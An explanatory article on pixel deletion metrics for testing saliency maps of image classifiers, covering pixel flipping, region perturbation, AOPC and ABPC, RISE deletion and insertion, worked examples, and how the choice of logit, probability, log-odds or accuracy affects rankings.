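# Pixel deletion metrics for evaluating saliency explanations of image classifiers

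## Saliency maps and why they are tested by deleting pixels

A saliency map explains one prediction by an image classifier with an array of numbers, each giving one pixel's importance to that prediction. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A deletion metric tests the map by removing the pixels it ranks highest, a few at a time, and recording how the classifier's output changes. If the map identifies the pixels the classifier relied on, the output should change quickly. The test dates from 2015 and is still in routine use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, compares saliency maps by replacing 112 pixels at a time with the mean of the image and measuring how far the output for the class drops.

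### Logits and softmax

An image classifier is a function, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it knows. These raw numbers are the logits. They have no fixed scale, they can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

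$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The division also makes each class's probability depend on the logits of the other classes. If a classifier with only three classes, dog, cat and car, gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the cat and car logits each fall by 1 and the dog logit stays the same, the probability of "dog" rises to 84%, with no new evidence for a dog. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for the image that a network would rate highest for a given class, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the logit because a search on the probability could succeed just by lowering the other classes' logits. Anyone who runs a deletion test must also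 choose which score to measure, such as the logit or the probability.

### Saliency maps and the methods that make them

Simonyan and colleagues framed saliency mapping as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on a classifier's logit for a given class. In a linear classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, so they approximated the logit near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives. For a colour image, they kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels.

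Researchers call a procedure that produces saliency maps an attribution method. Six of them come up again and again in work on deletion:

- Gradient maps, as just described, rank a pixel high if a tiny change to it would move the logit a lot.
- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image (often a black one) to the real image and multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the reference.
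- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sends the output score backwards through the network, splitting it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs, typically in proportion to what they contributed, until the score lies on the pixels.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap.
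- Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moves a grey square across the image and records the classifier's output at each position.
- RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the probability of the class high.

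These methods produce visibly different maps of the same prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares three of them. Occlusion marked out rough regions, Integrated Gradients scattered evidence for and against the class over individual pixels, and LRP fell somewhere in between. The paper also compares the file sizes of the compressed heatmaps, which for the VGG-16 network averaged 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients. A small file suggests a map that people can take in easily, but file size doesn't measure whether the map describes the classifier correctly.

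### Faithfulness is not agreement with people

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the classifier used to make its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms apply equally well to images. An explanation can have either property without the other. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will believe it.

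Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. Suppose the classifier labels the image "car" partly because of the road. A faithful map will then give the road some weight. A researcher who grades maps against a hand-drawn box around the car will score that map lower than one that covers only the car, even though the second map misrepresents the classifier.

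Real classifiers do use backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and trained networks on versions in which a black patch or a piece of background covered the object. The networks still classified around 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs depended on backgrounds less, but replacing a background of the right class with a random one still lowered their accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points.

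Newer models also rely on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) show that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, correctly identifies a water ouzel from the surrounding water. When they used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of setting, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, though some classes were hardly affected and others lost more than 50 points. They put the share of background-driven errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs at only 9.1%, but they identified those errors by checking whether a saliency map overlapped the object or the background, so the figure depends on the accuracy of the maps.

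Maps can also look good but do poorly under test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. In the malignant case they display, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion, but a deletion test over the whole test set clearly separated those methods. On a summary measure where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the closely related HiResCAM scored 0.417, against 0.512 for removing patches in random order. The network was right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this does not excuse the maps, because a faithful map should show what the classifier does even when the classifier is poor.

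Odd-looking saliency maps are hard to judge by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf beneath. The network may have used the leaf as evidence, or the attribution method may have highlighted it in error, and it is impossible to tell which from the picture alone.

### Why deletion stands in for the right answer

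Machine learning researchers can usually check a model's outputs against known correct answers, but saliency maps usually have none. People can label where the dog is in a photograph, but a correct saliency map would show which pixels the network used to classify the image as "dog". Samek and colleagues point out that an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to draw that map. Saliency maps are made because nobody has that understanding. Image datasets therefore come with class labels, and sometimes with boxes or outlines, but hardly ever with true saliency maps. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) gives this lack as the reason evaluation remains difficult, and describes removing pixels as a common way to cope with it.

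Deletion metrics test a saliency map on the classifier itself, so they do not need a ground-truth explanation to compare it with. If the map ranks pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should degrade the classifier's output, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this without human labels or access to the network's internals.

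Zeiler and Fergus had already moved a single grey square across images to test whether their network recognised objects or only their surroundings. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network classified the image as "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view, the classification changed to "tennis ball". Selvaraju and colleagues then used occlusion maps as a reference for grading other maps. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two. However, 0.254 is a weak correlation, and occlusion is itself an attribution method with limitations. A deletion test uses no reference map and directly measures how deleting pixels in the order each map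 ranks them affects the network's output.

Deletion tests have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out early. An image with pixels missing may look like nothing in the training set, and the classifier's score may fall for that reason alone. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the image from faults in the classifier and faults in the attribution method. They argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms instead, but most of the field has continued to use deletion tests.

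### The first pixel-flipping experiment

Bach and colleagues ran the first pixel-flipping experiment in the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, with images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training iterations. During training, they shifted the digits by up to four pixels in each direction so that the network would have to rely on shape rather than position.

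They also scaled the pixels to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so a blank pixel can make as large a contribution to the sums in the network's first layer as a black one. If white were 0, a blank pixel would contribute nothing to those sums.

To flip a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1. Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to fully black or fully white, so flipping usually swaps black and white. They computed the LRP map of each digit for its true class, flipped pixels in an order based on the map, and averaged the network's predictions over the test images of two classes, 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

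The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but only very slowly when they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. All flips were about equally large, so the difference came from using the LRP scores to choose the pixels. The pattern held when they averaged over all ten digits and compared the true class with the strongest wrong one. When they flipped high-scoring pixels first, another class eventually overtook the true one. For this comparison they also plotted a curve for randomly picked pixels, the control that later studies call a random ordering.

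LRP also gives negative scores to pixels that count against a class, and Bach and colleagues tested these separately. They took images of threes, computed the map for the class "eight", and flipped the most negative pixels first, which removes the evidence against an eight. The prediction for "three" dropped steeply, and after enough flips the network classified the digits as eights. Turning fours into nines this way worked less well. The prediction for "nine" rose only moderately, because the flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick.

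The experiment compared LRP's high scores with its own low scores, but not with the scores of a rival attribution method. It therefore supports the claim that LRP's ranking carries real information about the network, but doesn't show whether another ranking would carry more. Bach and colleagues called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and conceded that using digits slightly favoured them. Networks learn digits well, and people and networks are more likely to rely on the same features in a digit than in a natural scene.

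### Why not check the map against the outline?

A simpler test would check whether the high scores fall on the ink, since the ink in an MNIST image is the object. Bach and colleagues decided against this because blank pixels can be evidence. A four differs from a nine partly by the gap at the top, where a nine would have a stroke closing the loop. Similarly, the empty left side of a three distinguishes it from an eight. In both cases LRP put strong positive scores on the empty areas, which the simpler test would count as mistakes.

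They then checked whether the network used the gaps by flipping only pixels outside the digit, again starting with the highest scores. The predictions for "three" and "four" fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. So the blank pixels mattered, and an outline of the digit would have been the wrong standard for judging the scores. The result also shows that flipping can draw as well as erase. Filling in the left side of a three removes evidence for a three and adds evidence for an eight, and the fall in the prediction doesn't separate the two effects.

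For photographs, they also distrusted outlines because a classifier that processes the whole image can use context, as in the example of the car on the road. In their maps, blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane".

They also expected flipping to be harder with photographs. Flipping multiplies a pixel's value by −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which turns black into white but barely changes mid-grey, whose value is near zero. The tester has to replace mid-grey pixels with something else, and no single replacement suits every picture. They noted that a grey box may hide a flower but won't do much to hide a grey road or a koala's fur. They thought that researchers might have to build a different mask for each category.

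## How a deletion test is run, step by step

Apart from the way they remove pixels, deletion tests on photographs follow much the same procedure as the 2015 experiment on digits:

1. Compute a saliency map of the image for one class, with one number per pixel.
2. Sort the pixels by that number, usually from highest to lowest.
3. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its score for the class.
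4. Replace the first batch of pixels with something that carries little information, such as black or random noise.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its score for the same class.
6. Replace the next batch, run the classifier again, and continue until a chosen share of the pixels has gone.
7. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed, which gives the deletion curve, and summarise the curve in one number, usually an area.
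8. Average that number over many images.

The removals accumulate, so the tenth altered image lacks the first ten batches of pixels. The tester takes the removal order from the saliency map of the intact image and does not compute a new map after each batch.

### What the tester has to choose

The procedure leaves at least six settings open:

- The unit of removal can be a single pixel or a patch of neighbouring pixels.
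- The batch size is the number of units that go at each stage.
- The share removed can be anything from a few per cent of the image to all of it.
- The replacement value can be black, the mean colour, noise or a blurred copy of the same region.
- The class can be the one the classifier predicts or the true one. It stays the same throughout the test, even if another class overtakes it.
- The score can be the logit of the class, its probability, its log-odds or, over many images, the share still classified correctly.

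The choice of batch size depends partly on how much computation is available. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take that many runs of the classifier for every image and every map. Larger batches take less computation but can hide differences between maps. Xplique's *Deletion*, the documentation for a software library's deletion test, gives a default of ten steps and warns that the number of steps can change the score drastically. Suppose that the probability falls from 1 to 0 once a certain set of pixels has been removed, and that one map's order removes the whole set within the first 1% of pixels while another's takes 9%. With ten steps, both curves drop from 1 to 0 at the first step, so both have an area of 0.05. With 100 steps, the areas are 0.005 and 0.085.

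The problem gets worse as images get larger. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, explain classifiers for industrial photographs and microscope slides. They also built artificial scenes in which the classifier had to find a checkerboard between 16 and 256 pixels wide. On an image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, a step of 1% removes about 671,000 pixels, ten times the area of the largest checkerboard, so one step could remove all the evidence. Danese and colleagues therefore report deletion scores for their high-resolution images with logarithmically spaced steps, which are very small at first.

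Step 1 also requires choosing how to combine scores across colour channels, because many attribution methods score each of a pixel's three colour values separately. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, keeps the largest absolute value of the three, as Simonyan and colleagues did for gradient maps. Xplique, however, advises against taking absolute values when a map contains negative scores. If a pixel scores −0.8 because it counts against the class, taking the absolute value moves it from the end of the deletion order to near the front. Removing it early may raise the score for the class instead of lowering it.

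The test also needs a rule for ordering pixels with tied scores. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so many pixels may have the same score. Danese and colleagues' own method gives many patches a score of zero, so they added a second, denser estimate with a small weight to break the ties.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists many more variants in an online catalogue of evaluation metrics. Some researchers remove a fixed number of pixels at once and record a single change in the score. Others count how many pixels they must remove before the predicted class changes, or repeat the test for every class rather than only the predicted one.

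### Region perturbation

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They removed small regions instead of single pixels and called this region perturbation.

In their notation, a saliency map gives an ordered list of locations $(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L)$, with the most relevant first. A function $g(x, r)$ takes an image $x$ and removes the information around location $r$. Removing the most relevant regions first (MoRF) produces a series of images:

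$$x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{MoRF}},\, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L$$

If $f$ is the classifier's score for the class, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the images. Each term is the drop in score from the intact image to stage $k$, so AOPC is the average drop, and a larger value is better. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to zero at the first step, AOPC is therefore slightly below 0.9.

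Removing the least relevant regions first (LeRF) uses the same list backwards:

$$x^{(0)}_{\text{LeRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{LeRF}},\, r_{L+1-k}\right)$$

For this to start with unimportant regions, the list has to cover the whole image. With a good map, the score should stay close to its original value for a long time and drop only near the end. Samek and colleagues combined the two orders in the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC):

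$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle$$

A larger gap is better. ABPC was introduced to compare four ways of filling a region, since a good replacement should remove the class when it covers relevant regions and leave it intact when it covers irrelevant ones. The subtraction also cancels out any drop in score that the replacement causes equally in both orders just by making the image look strange.

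For their main experiment, they divided each image into non-overlapping patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. They replaced one patch per step with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to average out the effect of the random colours. They used 5,040 images each from the scene datasets SUN397 and MIT Places and from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition dataset. They explained the network's predicted class, so the test needed no labels.

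They chose noise because they considered a region highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They stopped early because they were interested in the most relevant regions, not the order of the irrelevant ones. The calculation was also heavy for the time, taking about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations of 5,040 images each.

The experiment compared LRP, gradient maps (which the paper calls sensitivity maps), deconvolution and a random ordering. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, sends a network's output back towards the pixels through the same filters but discards negative signals. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and scored clearly higher than the random ordering.

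Gradient maps scored below the random ordering on SUN397, and on MIT Places they clearly beat it only in the early steps, although the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so its derivatives may be unreliable on the less familiar SUN397 images. They also point out that a gradient describes the effect of a small change to a pixel, while the test replaces whole regions. The low scores may therefore reflect this mismatch.

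The gaps between the attribution methods and random ordering were much smaller on the two scene datasets than on ILSVRC2012. In a cluttered scene, evidence for the class is almost everywhere, so a random patch is likely to contain some of it. An AOPC score is therefore hard to interpret without the random-ordering score for the same images.

The five researchers who ran this comparison had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test does not favour their method, because it doesn't use the rule by which LRP divides up the output. They think their setup put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP treats a score of zero as complete uncertainty, while a network trained on many classes probably reaches that state at a positive score. Still, they ran LRP with fixed settings from their earlier work and compared it with only two other methods.

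A smaller experiment shows that AOPC depends on the network as well as the map. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and computed AOPC at different points in training. AOPC roughly tracked the network's performance, which they saw as a possible way to judge networks without labels. It also means that an AOPC from one network is a poor basis for judging a map from another.

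### Deletion and insertion in RISE

In the paper that introduced RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the area over the curve with the area under it and added a second test that runs in the opposite direction. Many later papers use both tests.

Their deletion algorithm first records the probability of the class for the intact image. It then sets the next $N$ pixels in the map's order to zero, records the probability again, and repeats this until every pixel is zero. If $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the recorded probabilities, the trapezoidal rule gives the area under the curve:

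$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

A low deletion AUC is better because it means the probability fell early. For example, a curve that stayed at 1 until 10% of the pixels were gone and then fell straight to zero would have an AUC of 0.1.

The insertion algorithm starts with a blurred copy of the image. At each step, it restores the next $N$ pixels to their original values, again with the most important first, and records the probability. It repeats this until the whole image is restored. The insertion AUC is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better.

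The deletion and insertion tests use different replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that any replacement can add false evidence. For example, if the first pixels inserted on a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may give "balloon" a high probability. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because the inserted region has no sharp edge around it. Petsiuk and colleagues adopted the blurred canvas for insertion, where it also gave higher scores for every attribution method.

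For deletion, they replaced pixels with constant values because they found that blurring did not remove enough. When a small region is blurred, a good classifier can often still recognise the object from the surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. They describe the goal of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is a questionable reason for choosing a replacement. A constant patch may also lower the probability just by looking odd, whether or not the map is accurate.

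Four attribution methods were tested on the ImageNet validation images. Each method explained the class with the highest probability. The sliding window method occludes squares of 64 by 64 pixels. LIME hides random combinations of segments of the image and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
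| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 is only 0.0034, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. Its other leads are larger. RISE also used far more computation, with 8,000 masked images for each ResNet50 map and 4,000 for each VGG16 map, against 1,000 samples for LIME. The table doesn't include a random ordering, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any method is.

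RISE also resembles the deletion test, on which it scores best, because both set pixels to zero and record the probability of the class. This resemblance doesn't make the result wrong, since a faithful map should predict the effect of removing pixels. But the result may not hold for other replacement values or other scores.

Insertion scores are better for ResNet50, but all four deletion scores are better (lower) for VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless write that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from the more accurate network. One possible reason for the deletion result is that the deletion AUC depends on how high the curve starts. If a less confident network gave half the probability at every stage, the deletion AUC would halve and the map would appear better. AOPC would also halve, but this would make the map appear worse. *FRInGe* deals with this by rescaling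 each curve by the gap between the probabilities for the original and the blurred image.

### The same name for different tests

Recent papers often say they follow an established protocol but change parts of it. *FRInGe* cites RISE for its deletion test but replaces deleted pixels with blurred ones, which Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, had rejected for deletion. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) also uses a strong blur. It removes 1.8% of the pixels at each step and runs the test on 500 images.

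*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion" score but removes the least relevant pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. It also leaves out images that the network misclassifies and stops after removing 90% of the pixels. A reader who assumed the RISE convention would read its ranking of methods in reverse.

Software defaults also differ. Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, cites the 2015 paper for its region perturbation metric, but by default it fills patches of 8 by 8 pixels with black, while the paper used noise in 9 by 9 patches. The pixel-flipping function in Quantus replaces one pixel per step, also with black.

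| Source | Order | Stages | Share removed | Replacement | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | MoRF | 100 patches, one per step | 15.7% | Uniform noise | Higher AOPC |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion | MoRF | $N$ pixels per step | 100% | Zero | Lower area |
| Quantus, region perturbation | MoRF | 100 patches, one per step | 12.8% of a 224 by 224 image | Black | Lower area |
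| Xplique | MoRF | 10 steps | 100% | Zero | Lower area |
| *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* | MoRF | 1.8% of pixels per step | 100% | Strong blur | Lower area |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | LeRF | 128 levels | 90% | Channel mean | Higher area |

The recorded score can differ between libraries without the user noticing. Quantus applies softmax by default and so records probabilities. Xplique records whatever the model returns unless the user asks for softmax, so a model that returns logits will produce a curve of logits. Deletion results for the same maps may therefore not be comparable across the two libraries. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend reading a metric's original publication first and list the replacement method among the settings that usually change results significantly.

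### A worked example

Suppose an image has only three regions, A, B and C, and a saliency map ranks them in that order. The classifier gives the intact image a probability of 0.9. Under MoRF, the tester removes A, then B, then C. Under LeRF, the tester starts with C. The recorded probabilities are:

| Regions removed | MoRF | Drop under MoRF | LeRF | Gap between LeRF and MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
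| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

There are three steps, so $L = 3$ and the average runs over four stages:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8}{4} = 0.425$$

For the deletion AUC, each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{0.75 + 0.45 + 0.2}{3} \approx 0.467$$

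The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves is

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{0 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0}{4} = 0.1625$$

ABPC also equals a map's AOPC minus the AOPC of the same map with its ranking reversed. In this example, the reversed map would rank the regions C, B, A, so its MoRF curve would be the LeRF column and its AOPC would be 0.2625. Subtracting this from the original map's AOPC of 0.425 gives 0.1625, the same ABPC as before.

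AOPC and the deletion AUC summarize the same curve. The mean of the four MoRF probabilities is 0.475, and AOPC is the intact score, 0.9, minus that mean. The deletion AUC differs slightly from 0.475 because the trapezoidal rule gives the first and last points half the weight of the others. If both measures used the same weight for each stage, AOPC would equal the intact score minus the deletion AUC. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts both measures into one notation.

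The two measures often rank maps identically. When the tester replaces the whole image with one constant colour, all the maps' curves have the same starting probability and the same final probability. The end points then add the same amount to every map's result, so their weight doesn't affect the ranking.

If the test stops early, the final probability differs from map to map, so AOPC and the trapezoidal area under the curve can rank the maps differently. Suppose one map gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and another gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.25. The second map does better on AOPC (0.317 against 0.3, where higher is better), but the first does better on area (0.575 against 0.5875, where lower is better). Differences this small would matter only when maps have close scores, as they often do in published tables.

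### Only the order of the pixels counts

The values in the saliency map affect these calculations only by ranking the pixels. The ranking determines which pixels are removed at each stage, and the result is then calculated from the classifier's scores alone. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, the map appears only through the sets of its $k$ highest-ranked pixels, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

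In the example above, a map with the scores 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for A, B and C would get the same results as a map with 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. As heatmaps, the first would suggest that all three regions matter, and the second that the classifier relies almost entirely on A. Removing A alone lowers the probability by only 0.3, which fits the first map better, but that does not improve the first map's results.

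Rescaling a map therefore does not change the deletion result, as long as the pixels stay in the same order. Quantus, for instance, divides a map by its largest value by default, which preserves the order. Smoothing a map can change the result because it can move pixels up or down the order.

The limitation matters most for attribution methods whose scores have a definite meaning. LRP's scores, for example, should add up to the classifier's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes a similar property of Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference image. A deletion test checks neither sum. Squaring every score in a map with no negative values would make the sums wrong but leave the deletion AUC unchanged.

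Some measures do use the scores' values. Explanation infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, uses the scores to predict how much the output will change when the image changes, and averages the squared error of those predictions. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* argues that relying on order alone makes existing measures inconsistent. It keeps the deletion procedure but adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match the changes in the classifier's response.

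## Log-odds, accuracy or probability as the score

The result of a deletion test depends on the saliency map's pixel order and the score the tester records at each step. This score can be the class's logit, probability or log-odds, or the accuracy over many images. All four come from the same logits, but they can lead to different rankings of the same saliency maps.

### The formulas

Suppose that a classifier with $K$ classes gives an altered image the logits $S_1, \dots, S_K$, and that the map explains class $c$.

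| Score | Formula | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $S_c$ | Any number | Evidence for $c$, whatever happens to the other classes |
| Probability | $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$ | 0 to 1 | The share of the total that $c$ receives |
| Log-odds against one class $t$ | $\log (P_c / P_t)$ | Any number | How far $c$ is ahead of $t$ |
| Log-odds against all other classes | $\log (P_c / (1 - P_c))$ | Any number | How far $c$ is ahead of the rest combined |
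| Accuracy | Share of images with $S_c > S_k$ for every $k \neq c$ | 0 to 1 | How often $c$ still comes first |

The log-odds between two classes equal the difference of their logits, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum and the sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{P_c}{P_t} = \log\frac{\exp S_c \,/ \sum_k \exp S_k}{\exp S_t \,/ \sum_k \exp S_k} = \log\frac{\exp S_c}{\exp S_t} = S_c - S_t$$

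The log-odds between two classes do not depend on the logit of any third class. In the earlier example, a photograph had logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car", so the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" are 1. If the "car" logit rises to 5, the probability of "dog" falls from 67% to 5%, but its log-odds against "cat" are still 1.

The log-odds of one class against all the others do depend on every logit:

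$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k$$

For "dog" in the original example this gives $2 - \log(e^1 + e^0)$, or about 0.69. The two kinds of log-odds are equal when there are only two classes, but they can differ widely when there are 1,000. If one class's logit is 1 higher than each of the other 999, its log-odds are 1 against any single class but $1 - \log 999$, about −5.9, against all of them together. Its probability is only 0.3%, even though it is the top class. If a paper mentions only "log-odds", the term could refer to either kind.

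The tester can measure accuracy by comparing the prediction for the altered image with either the true label or the prediction for the intact image. If the true label is the standard, deletion can only improve the score of an image that the classifier initially got wrong. Using the original prediction instead means that every image starts out correct. This is the better standard for faithfulness, because a faithful map should explain the classifier's mistakes too.

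### Saturation

If $z$ is the log-odds of a class against all others, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this curve is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is a half and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. The same fall of 5 in log-odds therefore has very different effects on the probability:

| Log-odds before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|
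| 10 to 5 | 99.995% to 99.3% |
| 2.5 to −2.5 | 92% to 8% |
| −5 to −10 | 0.7% to 0.005% |

Because probability saturates, a region's apparent importance depends on when it is removed. Suppose an image starts with log-odds of 6 and has two regions that contribute 3 each. Removing one region lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and then removing the other lowers it further to 0.5. The second removal appears to matter ten times as much as the first, regardless of which region is removed first, even though each removal lowers the log-odds by 3.

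The same problem arises when making saliency maps. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the output for an image with the output for a reference image and divides the difference among the pixels. They give the example of a classifier whose logit is the sum of two inputs, both zero in the reference. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the first input gets all of the 0.5 difference. If both inputs are 100, each adds twice as much to the logit as the first did before, but the probability still cannot exceed 1, so each gets only 0.25. They therefore use DeepLIFT to explain the logit rather than the probability.

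Saturation is a fault in a deletion test for some purposes but not others. Few people who act on a prediction would care whether the classifier is 99.995% or 99.3% sure. But a tester who wants to know whether the first batch of pixels contained evidence for the class will miss a large effect by looking only at the probability.

### The threshold in accuracy

For a single image, accuracy is 1 if the target class scores highest and 0 otherwise. In a two-class problem, deleting pixels can therefore lower the log-odds from 6 to 0.2 without changing accuracy, but a further fall to −0.2 changes it from 1 to 0. The curve of accuracy against pixels deleted becomes smooth only when averaged over many images.

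How much an image must change before the classifier's prediction flips depends on the probabilities of the other classes. If a classifier gives two similar dog breeds probabilities of 41% and 40%, almost any alteration can swap their order, and the image then counts as a success for whichever saliency map is being tested. If the second most probable class is far behind, the same alteration has no effect on accuracy.

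### The raw logit

The logit does not saturate, and it matches what many attribution methods explain. A curve of logits therefore tests gradient maps, for example, on the quantity they describe. The disadvantage is that logits have no natural zero. Adding a constant $a$ to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + a)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + a)} = \frac{e^a \exp S_c}{e^a \sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

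Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. If removing a patch lowers every logit by 3, the logit curve drops by 3, while the probabilities, the log-odds and the prediction all stay the same. Conversely, if removing a patch leaves the dog logit at 2 but raises the cat logit from 1 to 6, the dog logit curve stays flat, although the classifier now predicts "cat".

Shrikumar and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting each pixel's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to the class they are explaining. A tester could similarly use the logit of the class minus the mean of all the logits as the score.

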